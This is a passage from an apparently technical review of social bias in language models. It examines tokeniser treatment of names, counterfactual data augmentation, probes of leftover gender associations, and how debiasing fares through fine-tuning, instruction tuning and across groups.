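A model that processes single bytes needs no learned vocabulary from which a marker could be missing. Every skin-tone modifier takes four bytes, so the five tones automatically have token parity in such a model. A skin-toned emoji is still longer than the plain one, which has no modifier.

Names would be less equal in length. *Mary* takes four bytes and *Amara* five, however common either name is, so frequent names lose their advantage but short ones don't. Accented letters and non-Latin scripts also affect the count. *Zoë* takes four bytes for three letters when *ë* is encoded as a single character, and a name in Cyrillic takes two bytes per letter.

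Reading one byte at a time also makes the input very long, so newer designs group the bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small model to estimate how predictable the next byte is, and groups predictable bytes into longer patches. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, its Gini coefficient was 0.212, hardly better than the 0.220 of ordinary BPE. They suggest that this grouping does nothing to correct imbalances in the training text. The same could happen with names, because the small model will predict the rest of a common name more easily than the rest of a rare one. Frequency would then again affect how names are split, even without a vocabulary.

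Another method tested, MYTE, replaces the standard bytes with codes based on meaningful parts of words. Its token counts were much more even, with a Gini coefficient of 0.086, and it did best at translation. But it turned the training text into 269 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for ordinary BPE, and training took more than four times as long.

### From languages to social groups

A tokeniser can be perfectly fair to English as a whole and still split Black women's names more often than White men's, because parity between languages does not ensure parity between social groups within the same language. Foroutan and colleagues define fairness purely by token counts, and only between languages.

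Their rule could be adapted by applying it to groups of names instead of languages. The toy text from the first section, with *mary* ten times, *many* six times, *try* three times and *amara* once, shows what might happen. In this example, *mary* and *amara* each stand for a group, and each merge comes from the name that currently takes more tokens. All the pairs within *amara* are equally frequent, so the order of merges below is one of several possible.

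| Merges so far | Ordinary BPE | Tokens in *mary* / *amara* | Parity rule | Tokens in *mary* / *amara* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 / 5 | – | 4 / 5 |
| 1 | m + a | 3 / 4 | m + a | 3 / 4 |
| 2 | r + y | 2 / 4 | ma + r | 2 / 3 |
| 3 | ma + ry | 1 / 4 | a + mar | 2 / 2 |

After three merges, both names take two tokens. The rule shortened *amara* but kept *mary* from becoming a single token, and the whole text now takes 49 tokens instead of 38. The new piece *amar* occurs only once, so the model would have almost no data to learn its embedding from.

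Real names would raise further difficulties. Token counts can be compared across languages by using translations of the same sentence, but names have no translations, and some are longer than others. A developer would have to decide whether a ten-letter name should take as few tokens as a four-letter one. The developer would also have to assign each name to a group, although many names are common in several.

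No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have equalised the tokens of names or skin-toned emoji and then measured the bias again. There is recent evidence that tokenisers treat these markers unequally, but the best evidence that equal tokens help still comes from one pronoun in small models from 2023.

Some recent work on fairness avoids split markers instead of repairing them. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) describes a training method for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The method equalises how the model treats comparable identity terms, but it uses only terms that the tokeniser keeps whole after a space. The training therefore acts on the term itself and not on a fragment that other words share. However, a group whose markers are all split gets no direct benefit.

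## Checking whether the association is still in the model

A model trained on swapped text can give *nurse* the same probability after "he is a" and "she is a" and still connect nursing with women in other ways. Tests that use the words on the swap list will miss this, because the training evened out those words.

### What the swaps leave in place

Let *u* and *w* be two words that are not on the list, and let *P*(*u*, *w*) be the share of sentences that contain both. The swapped copy of such a sentence still contains both words, so two-sided augmentation gives

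*P*′(*u*, *w*) = ½[*P*(*u*, *w*) + *P*(*u*, *w*)] = *P*(*u*, *w*).

The swaps therefore don't change how often two unlisted words occur together. If *netball* and *nurse* both appear mostly in text about women, they will still appear in the same sentences afterwards. A name missing from the list, such as *Amara*, will also appear alongside *nurse* as often as before, even though the pronoun in half of those sentences is now *he*.

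Words become similar in a model when they appear in similar contexts. Before the swaps, *nurse* and *receptionist* both tended to appear with *she*. Afterwards they appear equally with *he* and *she*, as *engineer* does, so the pronouns no longer make them more similar to each other than to *engineer*. But they still share *netball*, *Amara* and every other word associated with women that isn't on the swap list. A longer list should weaken the grouping further, but no list will include every such word.

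A group of similar words does little harm unless something connects it with women, as an unlisted name or later training can. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions that favoured men, and the model learns to mark down applications that mention netball. Because *netball* and *nurse* have similar embeddings, it may also mark down applications from nurses, even if they contain no pronouns.

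### Clusters in word embeddings

The best-known evidence of leftover groups comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which tested two methods that, unlike counterfactual data augmentation, leave the training text unchanged. Both work on the gender direction, which is the embedding of *he* minus the embedding of *she*. One removes that direction from the finished embeddings of all words that are not openly gendered. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

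A toy example shows why similar words stay together. The coordinates are invented, and the first one stands for gender.

| Word | Gender | Care | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| receptionist | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| engineer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Deleting the gender column makes *nurse*, *receptionist* and *engineer* each as close to *he* as to *she*. But the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* stays at 0.99, and the cosine between *nurse* and *engineer* only rises from −0.10 to 0.25. Anyone who knows that receptionists are mostly women can still guess the stereotype about nurses from how close the two words are.

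To see whether real embeddings behave this way, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that originally leaned most male and the 500 that leaned most female, and had a program sort them into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. They then correlated each word's original bias with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

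| Test | Direction removed: before | Direction removed: after | Single coordinate: ordinary embeddings | Single coordinate: after dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that fits their original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words the classifier labels correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Most of the structure survived both methods, and which method left more of it depends on the test. The tested words were the most biased in vocabularies of 26,189 and 47,698 words, so the figures may overstate what remains among words with milder associations. Still, they are good evidence that a score based on the gender direction can fall to zero while the structure stays in the embeddings.

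Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied the same kind of test to CDA later that year. They trained embeddings on news text and Wikipedia, with and without swaps. Their association tests also show what happens to unlisted markers. The test for art and mathematics uses words such as *he* and *sister*, while the one for career and family uses first names. These are the WEAT effect sizes for the news text, where 0 means no association.

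| Training text | Art and mathematics (gendered words) | Career and family (first names) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| Plain CDA | 0.67 | 1.79 |
| Substitution with names swapped too | −0.19 | 1.45 |

Plain CDA halved the association for words on its list but did not change it for names. Swapping names as well reduced the association for names, but it remained statistically significant. On Wikipedia, plain CDA barely changed either association.

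Hall Maudslay and colleagues score the clusters using the V-measure, which is 1 if two clusters match the words' original genders exactly and 0 if they are unrelated to gender. It was close to 1 for the unaltered text. Substitution with name swapping reduced it to 0.420 for news (a fall of 58%) and 0.609 for Wikipedia (39%). Clusters from all the versions without name swapping matched gender significantly more closely. A projection method that used the same 5,000 names reduced the V-measure by only 11% and 1%, so the longer list alone doesn't explain the success.

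These reductions sound larger than they are. If the clusters are equal in size and each contains the same share *e* of misplaced words, then

V = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

A V-measure of 0.420 corresponds to about 14% misplaced words, and 0.609 to about 8%. Roughly nine words in ten would still have ended up with others of the same original gender. A classifier could also still recover the original gender of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words, even though this was the best result of any method in the study. (Gonen and Goldberg's identical figure for the first projection method is a coincidence, since it comes from other embeddings trained on other text.)

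Some of what remains may have nothing to do with gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that *engineer* and *car* would be associated even in a world without stereotypes, and no one should want to separate them. Clustering can't distinguish such links from leftover bias. The study does show that swapping names as well as pronouns and nouns removes more of the pattern than swapping pronouns and nouns alone.

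### Names sorted by group and token count

First names differ in race and token count as well as gender. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger tried to find out which of these a model reacts to. They sorted 686 names by race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), by gender, and by whether BERT's tokeniser splits them into one, two or three tokens. This gave 24 groups, most with 30 names.

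An and Rudinger fine-tuned BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, then placed each name in the questions. The people in these questions are interchangeable, so the name should make no difference to the answer. They generated many wrong answers and measured how often the model chose those containing a given word over the correct answer. For example, 5,457 of the wrong answers offered for *Nichelle* contained the word *violent*, and the model chose 183 of these over the correct answer, a rate of about 3.4%. They repeated this for 736 words, using 4.8 million questions in all, which gave each name a profile of 736 rates.

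To compare two groups, they averaged the profiles of three random names from each and assigned every name to the group with the nearer average. About half the assignments would be correct if the model treated the groups alike, but in most comparisons nearly all were correct.

Race mattered even when gender and token count were held fixed. The method perfectly separated the single-token names of Black women from those of White women. Gender usually mattered too. The single-token names of White men and White women were more than 80% separable, although those of Asian men and Asian women were indistinguishable. Token count mattered within a single race and gender, for example between Black women's one-token and three-token names. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same tendencies less strongly.

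An and Rudinger conclude that systems will keep treating groups unfairly unless developers address both causes. Race and gender remained recoverable among names that were already single tokens, so token parity would not have removed those differences. The evidence for an effect of token count is weaker, because the groups were not matched for how often each name occurs in text. When An and Rudinger counted 608 names in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the single-token names were more common on average. Some of the apparent effect of splitting could therefore be an effect of rarity. The 2026 study of matched names has the same problem.

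They then tried CDA, copying the training questions with new names chosen so that every group and token count appeared equally often. This made the training set 16 times as large. BERT fine-tuned on this set still answered about 60% of the questions correctly, and the groups were almost as easy to separate as before.

This result is discouraging for swapping names at the last stage, but it has limits. Separability measures whether two groups differ, not by how much, so the names could still have separated into the right groups even if the swaps had shrunk every gap between the profiles. BERT was also trained on the enlarged set for only one pass, after learning its embeddings for these names from a huge amount of unbalanced text. The experiment suggests that a short round of balanced training can't easily undo that earlier learning.

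An and Rudinger leave open what would happen if the names were balanced from the start, and point to the work of Qian and colleagues on rewriting pre-training text. Balancing names in pre-training might address two problems, because a rare name would appear in new contexts and would also stop being rare, although the tokeniser would still split it.

### Probing models pre-trained on swapped text

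Tokpo and colleagues partly answer this question for gendered words. They examined the BERT and ALBERT models that Webster and colleagues had pre-trained on swapped text with names unchanged. Their probe avoids the ambiguity of clusters because it was trained only on openly gendered words, so it can label *nurse* as female only if the embedding of *nurse* resembles those of openly female words.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on stereotyped words and the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5. It includes results for a method that removes a gender direction from the embeddings after training.

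| Model | BERT: accuracy | BERT: distance from 0.5 | ALBERT: accuracy | ALBERT: distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 78% | 0.20 | 83% | 0.33 |
| Pre-trained on swapped text | 75% | 0.16 | 63% | 0.12 |
| Gender direction removed | 76% | 0.02 | 82% | 0.02 |

Tokpo and colleagues conclude that such fixes can hide bias instead of resolving it. The last row shows this most clearly. The probe had almost no confidence in its prediction for each word, but its predictions were still correct about as often as before, and a later classifier could amplify that faint signal.

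For CDA, the conclusion fits BERT much better than ALBERT. Pre-training on swapped text hardly affected the probe's accuracy in BERT, but in ALBERT it removed most of what the probe could find. The published list contains 30 different male-stereotyped words and 21 female ones, so a probe that always answered "male" would be right about 59% of the time if each word counted equally. The probe's 63% accuracy in ALBERT is not far above that. The study doesn't explain why the two models differ so much. ALBERT is much smaller, but it also has a different design.

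Even in ALBERT, cleaner embeddings did not make a later classifier fairer. Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models to predict occupations from biographies, using seven jobs held mostly by women and seven held mostly by men. They trained on the original biographies, on biographies with gendered words and names deleted, and on the originals with swapped copies added. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of women and men whom the model classified correctly.

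| Biographies used for fine-tuning | BERT, public | BERT, swapped pre-training | ALBERT, public | ALBERT, swapped pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| Gendered words deleted | 12.5 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Swapped copies added | 12.2 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 11.5 |

Swapping at both stages produced the smallest gaps, and Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining the two. But the published margins are one to three points, so its advantage over swapping the biographies alone could be chance. More strikingly, none of this had much effect. A gap of more than 11 points remained after swaps in both pre-training and fine-tuning, even though the model's embeddings had lost most of the measured stereotype.

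### Whether an earlier fix survives fine-tuning

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model the bias again. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, examined this with RoBERTa on two tasks: predicting one of 28 occupations from a biography without pronouns, and recognising abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they removed a gender direction from the model's embeddings, added random noise to the embeddings, or started from a model with no pre-training, but they did not test CDA.

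These changes greatly altered the model's bias before fine-tuning but had little effect on it afterwards. No matter how strongly they removed the gender direction, the fine-tuned model was still about 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon correctly if the biography had originally used "he". Across occupations, the biases of the model with no pre-training correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary pre-trained model.

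Steed and colleagues then estimated how much of the final bias each stage explained. For the biographies, they fitted the equation

log(*T*) = β₀ + β₁*U* + β₂*D* + adjustments for the model and the test sentence,

where *T* is the accuracy for women in an occupation divided by the accuracy for men, *U* is the pre-trained model's preference for "she" over "he" with that occupation, and *D* is the share of women among its biographies in the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in *D* went with a 6.5% rise in *T*. A large fall in *U*, equal to what the fix achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%. In the comment task, the earlier bias mattered more, but the fine-tuning data still mattered most.

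Balancing the numbers of women and men in the fine-tuning data may not be enough. Steed and colleagues also tried discarding biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, and the biases hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones). Women's and men's biographies within an occupation may still mention different topics, and those topics may resemble the ones in other occupations. Swapped copies go further than discarding biographies because they put the same topics next to both sets of markers, but they can't change topics that reveal gender by themselves.

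The comment task also shows that pre-training still matters when the fine-tuning data contains no relevant examples. After the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as *gay* or *Muslim*, the pre-trained model kept nearly the same pattern of wrongly flagged comments, with a correlation of 0.93. It classified the single word *gay* as abusive. A model without pre-training lost the pattern because it had no other source for it. Fine-tuning data can therefore override an earlier association for the terms it includes, but the association can persist for other terms.

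Other studies report more encouraging results for fixes made before fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a model fine-tuned to be less biased on one task could remain less biased after ordinary fine-tuning on another. The fix was part of training on a related task, which may be why it lasted better than a change to the embeddings alone.

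*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* provides the strongest recent counterexample. It trained three language models from 2024 to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In Llama 3.1, the stereotyped answer fell from 78% to 53%. It then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment or credit risk from descriptions of people. Of 27 measures of unfairness between women and men, 23 improved, without a significant change in accuracy.

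Most of the improvements were small. On the income data, for example, Llama's gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than $50,000 fell from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. The questions used for the fix were about money, like the later tasks, whereas Steed and colleagues had removed a general gender direction. An earlier fix is probably more likely to last if it targets the associations the later task relies on.

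The study also combined the fix with CDA in the task data, by adding a copy of each description with the gender reversed. The benefit depended on how the researchers used the model. When they kept it frozen and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings, Llama's gap in predicted employment fell from 8.4 points to 7.1 with the fix alone, 8.0 with CDA alone and 1.4 with both. When they fine-tuned the model itself, the gap barely changed, from 5.1 points to 5.0 with both. The large gain with the frozen model is still a good reason to test the two together.

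### From base models to prompted and instruction-tuned ones

Many developers now adapt a model by writing a prompt. This gives the model no new training data that could override old associations, so more of the bias carries over, as one would expect. *Bias after Prompting* tested four instruction-tuned models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, or clearly referred to one. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

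A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, not that the bias is equally large. If every bias shrank to a tenth of its size, the correlation would be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the researchers asked the question directly, but the pattern stayed nearly the same. Telling Llama 3 8B to avoid bias changed little, and the correlation remained about 0.96.

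The researchers also compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Average bias, base | Average bias, instruction-tuned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.9 | 34.1 | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9 | 29.5 | 0.98 |

Instruction tuning slightly reduced these biases but left their pattern almost unchanged. The study establishes only a correlation. The base and tuned versions could share biases partly because the text used at both stages contains similar stereotypes, as Steed and colleagues argued about fine-tuning.

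*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the stages better by comparing models with different pre-trained bases, finetuned on different sets of instructions. Models with the same base had similar biases even when the instructions differed. However, these were cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), and associations with social groups may behave differently. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised the expertise in models' answers but left the ranking of demographic groups largely unchanged.

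Some biases begin in later training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) defines a bias as a model's strong preference for one answer to a set of prompts, and calls it deep if it survives rewording. The fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B scored 35.8% on this measure, compared with 17.8% for its base model, so fine-tuning must have added many of these biases. The deeper ones more often matched the base model's preferred answer. If the same is true of social stereotypes, the biases that are hardest to remove by changing the prompt are also those that CDA would have to address in pre-training.

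The pattern is different for decisions about people whose group is stated in the text. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found small demographic effects in base models and much larger ones in their instruction-tuned versions, so the larger effects can't simply be inherited from the base models. Gadhia and colleagues saw a similar change in stories about people whose gender was stated. OLMo 3's base model already described women somewhat more favourably than men. Later training made the stories less favourable to both, but the drop was smaller for women, so the gap widened.

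In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested eleven base and instruction-tuned models with short descriptions like those in social science surveys, varying details such as gender, nationality and job together. They also used the BBQ questions and had the models continue sentences from Wikipedia. The tuned models tended to judge marginalised groups more favourably in the survey, but negative biases persisted in less explicit tasks. Weeber and colleagues suspect that openly mentioning a group triggers polite behaviour learned in later training. If so, a favourable answer about a group is poor evidence that the underlying association has gone.

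None of these studies followed a base model trained on swapped text through instruction tuning, so it is unknown how much of CDA's effect would last. Any remaining association may show up in responses to indirect cues. Weeber and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models showed little prejudice when a text named a person's race but a good deal when the person wrote in African American English, particularly after training on human feedback. A swap list of names, pronouns and group labels would leave that dialect unchanged.

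## Checking whether the bias has moved to another group or direction

A fix can weaken the bias it targets and still leave the model no fairer overall. It may reverse the bias, so that a model that used to describe mechanics as men now describes them as women. It may also worsen the model's treatment of a group the fix did not target, which researchers call spillover. Tokeniser changes carry a similar risk, because adding whole tokens for *xe* sometimes lowered the correct use of *he*. Researchers can detect these problems only if they report scores separately for each group and direction.

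### How much of the gain comes from extra training

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on their gender-swapped text (B stands for billion parameters). They trained adapters for ten passes over a fairly small text of 18.7 million tokens. They compared the versions trained on plain and careful swaps with the untouched model and with the control, trained on unaltered text. The swapped text also differs from the control text because the researchers removed 13,452 sentences from it that their program had flagged as stereotypes.

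One of their bias tests comes from *RedditBias* (2021), which collected biased comments from Reddit. The score is a t-value that compares the probability the model assigns to these comments with the probability it assigns to the same comments about the other group. A negative score means the model assigns a higher probability to the biased comments, and a score between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance. Another test, HONEST, measures how often a model completes sentences about women and men with hurtful words. These are the results for the 8B model.

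| Training | HellaSwag accuracy | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (lower is better) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | BBQ, ambiguous gender questions (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | −4.75 | 0.147 | 64.1 | 0.112 |
| Control | 53.6% | −1.16 | 0.124 | 60.3 | 0.016 |
| Plain swaps | 54.0% | −1.41 | 0.117 | 63.1 | 0.056 |
| Careful swaps | 54.6% | −1.55 | 0.121 | 62.5 | 0.077 |

Most of the improvement on the four bias tests came from further training on this kind of text rather than from swapping the pronouns. The swapped versions improved on all four tests relative to the untouched model, but the control, trained without the swaps, improved more on RedditBias, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, and almost as much on HONEST. Further training also accounts for most of the loss in general ability, as HellaSwag accuracy fell slightly further in the control than in the swapped versions.

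The swaps had no clear benefit on these tests, but the results don't show that they made the model more biased than the control. All three trained versions have RedditBias scores within the range of chance, so their order means little. The CrowS-Pairs scores all fit a test of 320 sentence pairs, which would make the gap between the control and careful swapping only seven pairs. The paper also gives no indication of how much the scores would vary between training runs.

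The two smaller models started with less bias on RedditBias, where the untouched Qwen scored −1.42 and the untouched 1B model scored −1.24. The control again scored closer to zero than either swapped version. On CrowS-Pairs, swapping moved Qwen slightly further from 50, from 52.5 to 56.6 with plain swaps and to 53.8 with careful ones, while the control scored 51.3. The 1B model was a mild exception, scoring 61.3 and 61.6 after the swaps compared with 64.4 for the control, and its BBQ scores were also slightly better.

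### The shift on job sentences

The swaps had a much clearer effect on the researchers' own test, which has the model complete sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." and calculates the imbalance score DR separately for female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped jobs. In the 8B model, careful swapping lowered DR from 0.290 to 0.026 for male-stereotyped jobs but raised it from 0.211 to 0.245 for female-stereotyped jobs, where control fine-tuning lowered it to 0.100.

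With two groups, DR is how far each group's share is from 50%, so these scores convert easily into percentages. The next table gives the share of gendered words that were female, for female-stereotyped jobs and then for male-stereotyped ones. It includes models trained on an existing version of the text with many gendered words replaced by neutral ones.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
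|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 36% | 73% / 25% | 71% / 21% |
| Control | 85% / 29% | 72% / 19% | 60% / 20% |
| Neutral text | 86% / 46% | 66% / 22% | 55% / 23% |
| Plain swaps | 98% / 85% | 88% / 59% | 85% / 64% |
| Careful swaps | 95% / 65% | 87% / 51% | 74% / 47% |

In every model, both kinds of swap made female words more common for all the jobs. With careful swaps, this brought the male-stereotyped jobs close to an even split in the two Llama models, but it made the female-stereotyped jobs more one-sided. After plain swaps, all three models used mostly female words even for male-stereotyped jobs.

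Görge and colleagues describe the over-correction in the 8B model as minimal, which is fair if the comparison is with the untouched model: the figure for female-stereotyped jobs rose from 71% to 74%. But in the control, extra training on unaltered text lowered that figure to 60%, so the swaps account for a rise of more than 14 points. Without a control, a study can therefore underestimate the harm from the swaps as well as overestimate the benefit.

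A general shift towards female words could explain all of this, even if the link between job and gender were no weaker. To check, we can divide the odds of a female word for female-stereotyped jobs by the odds for male-stereotyped ones. This odds ratio would be 1 if the job's stereotype made no difference.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
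| Control | 13.1 | 11.0 | 6.1 |
| Neutral text | 7.3 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Plain swaps | 11.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Careful swaps | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

In the Llama models, the swaps cut the ratio by roughly 40% to 55% compared with the control, so part of the improvement is real. In Qwen, the reduction was small, and the model linked jobs with gender more strongly after the swaps than before any training. Neutral text did better than the swaps in Qwen and not much worse in the Llama models, without tilting the larger ones towards women. However, it worsened the 8B model's BBQ score from 0.112 to 0.155.

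### Why the correction overshoots

Görge and colleagues blame swapping words in only one direction, from male to female. The training text gained many examples of women in male-stereotyped jobs but hardly any of men in female-stereotyped ones, so little in it countered the association of nurses with women. Removing stereotyped sentences did not help much either, probably because leaving a stereotype out of a small text does not contradict what a model learned from a much larger one.

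An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that balanced examples are less likely to cause overshooting. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and its StereoSet stereotype score rarely fell below the ideal of 50. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another. With DPO, the score kept falling as training continued, so stopping near 50 would require careful timing.

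This difference makes sense because a model trained on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences predicts the text best when it has no preference. Training that always rewards the anti-stereotyped sentence can push the model past neutral into the opposite bias. Liu and colleagues' method trains a model to forget stereotyped sentences, and they reduced this overshoot by having it forget some anti-stereotyped sentences too. After 1,000 steps, GPT-2 Large had a stereotype score of 53.7 with this addition and 44.7 without it. However, balanced training reduced the bias more slowly, so a developer with little computing time might be tempted to use unbalanced text.

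### Gains for one group and losses for another

Chand and colleagues looked for spillover between gender, race, religion and profession in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. CDA was not among their four methods:

- Logit steering subtracts a bias direction from the model's internal state at one late layer.
- Activation patching does the same in the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes a small number of the model's parameters.
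- Prompt debiasing tells the model to avoid the stereotype.

Researchers aimed each method at one of four kinds of bias at a time, which gave 160 runs, and used StereoSet to measure all four kinds after each run. The combined score (ICAT) improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of runs. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 checks on the other three kinds of bias. If nothing had changed, about 2.5% of checks would show such a loss under a standard significance test.

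We can't tell from these two percentages how often a gain on one bias came with a loss on another in the same run. Chand and colleagues plot the runs and point out a dense cluster in which the targeted stereotype score improved while the others got worse, but they don't report what share of the runs fall in it.

Many of the losses may also reflect general damage to the model rather than bias that moved. Targeting race lowered the combined score for profession by 3.2 points on average, but targeting profession lowered that same score by as much. Language scores fell in seven of the ten models. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, but prompts did so in only 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%.

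Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest losses from fixes aimed at other biases. Chand and colleagues suggest that models store religion together with race and gender because people often write about them together. But religion had only 78 test items, compared with 976 for race, so some of these large changes could be noise.

It is unclear how far these results apply to CDA. Swapping *he* and *she* does not change how often *Muslim* and *violent* appear in the same sentence, so the new text should not by itself make the model more hostile to Muslims. By contrast, a method that subtracts a gender direction could also remove information about religion. But training with CDA still changes parameters that the model uses for many groups, so its effects could spill over to them.

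Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, come closer to this situation because they trained models on gender alone, using DPO instead of CDA, and then tested other groups. They made pairs of right and wrong answers from 3,847 BBQ questions about gender and trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer the right one. Average accuracy rose by 14.5%, 7.6% and 3.7% respectively, and every model improved on every group attribute they tested.

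These averages hid drops in accuracy on some ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is always that nobody can tell. Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. In Llama, it also fell on those about sexual orientation and disability.

A possible explanation is that the models became more likely to name a person. Accuracy on questions with a clear answer rose in all three models, by 26.4% in Mistral. The same tendency would cause mistakes on ambiguous questions, even if the models picked the stereotyped person and the other person equally often. Paraschou and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes. They also didn't train a control model in the same way on questions unrelated to gender. Such a control would also have revealed the part of Mistral's overall gain that came from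 learning to reply in the required format.

### Swapping several groups at once

A developer might try to avoid spillover by treating all groups together, but this needs longer word lists than most studies have used. According to *MAFIA* (2024), a widely used set from 2022 had 57 terms for gender but only 7 for race and 6 for religion. *MAFIA* used a language model to expand the lists to 68 pairs for gender, 156 for race and 86 for religion.

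Applying the same treatment to all groups can still produce very uneven results. Liu and colleagues used anti-stereotyped StereoSet sentences about gender, profession, race and religion instead of swapped text. The table shows the stereotype scores of four models before and after training on these sentences, with 50 being the ideal score.

| Model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
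| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 58.4 | 61.4 → 48.4 | 62.6 → 51.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 65.3 → 67.1 | 65.7 → 54.3 | 63.0 → 47.2 | 61.6 → 51.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.8 → 52.0 | 63.1 → 47.0 | 66.3 → 47.2 | 57.2 → 45.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 → 69.1 | 68.4 → 50.4 | 65.2 → 54.1 | 64.7 → 55.7 |

After training, GPT-2 Large's gender score got worse and its race score went past 50 in the other direction, although its overall score of 52.6 is close to the neutral value of 50. In Mistral, three of the four scores went past 50. Liu and colleagues point out that biases differ in strength, which makes it hard to choose the right amount of training text for each. Training GPT-2 Large long enough to correct its gender score would probably have pushed its race score further past 50.

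The results also depend on the benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, Llama's religion score improved from 74.3 to 51.4, while its gender score went well past 50. GPT-2 Large's religion score stayed at 71.4. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both include race, but Liu and colleagues note that StereoSet divides it by nationality and CrowS-Pairs by skin colour, so a fix for one may not work for the other.

Qian and colleagues' rewritten pre-training text is a better example of CDA across several groups. There too, the CrowS-Pairs score improved for gender but got worse for age, a difference that a single overall bias score would have hidden.

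Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, report such an overall score. They swapped words in English Wikipedia text, using pairs for gender and sets of three for race and religion, such as *Judaism*, *Christianity* and *Islam*, and trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on the result. They then tested it in five languages on sentences about gender, race, nationality and religion. Bias fell by 12.7% in English and by 3.9% to 6.3% in Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian.

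Zhou and Lu's score averages the size of the difference between paired sentences and ignores its direction, so a model that switched from preferring one group to preferring another by the same margin would score the same. The paper gives no separate results for each kind of bias after training, so religious bias could have risen while gender bias fell. Much of the benefit may not have come from the swaps. When Zhou and Lu instead fine-tuned the model on English text with more dropout, bias fell by 9.6% in English, and in Thai and Indonesian it fell slightly more than with CDA.

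Swapped sentences can also spread bias from one group to another. The version of CDA in *RedditBias* copies "that Muslim is dangerous" as "that Christian is dangerous" and trains a chatbot model on both. This may reduce the difference between the groups, but it adds a hostile statement about Christians and keeps the one about Muslims. Deleting openly hostile sentences seems better than swapping them.

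### When equal treatment is the wrong target

All the scores above treat a difference between groups as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair model must sometimes distinguish between groups. For example, compulsory military service in the United States has applied only to men, and a synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate for certain posts. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 give higher scores to models that treat groups alike.

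The objection applies directly to CDA, because two-sided augmentation evens out *conscripted* after *he* and *she* just as it does *nurse*.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions in each set call for different answers for different groups, and the other half call for treating the groups alike. Here are invented results for one set.

| Correct treatment | Model picks the right group | Model picks the other group | Model treats them alike |
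|---|---|---|---|
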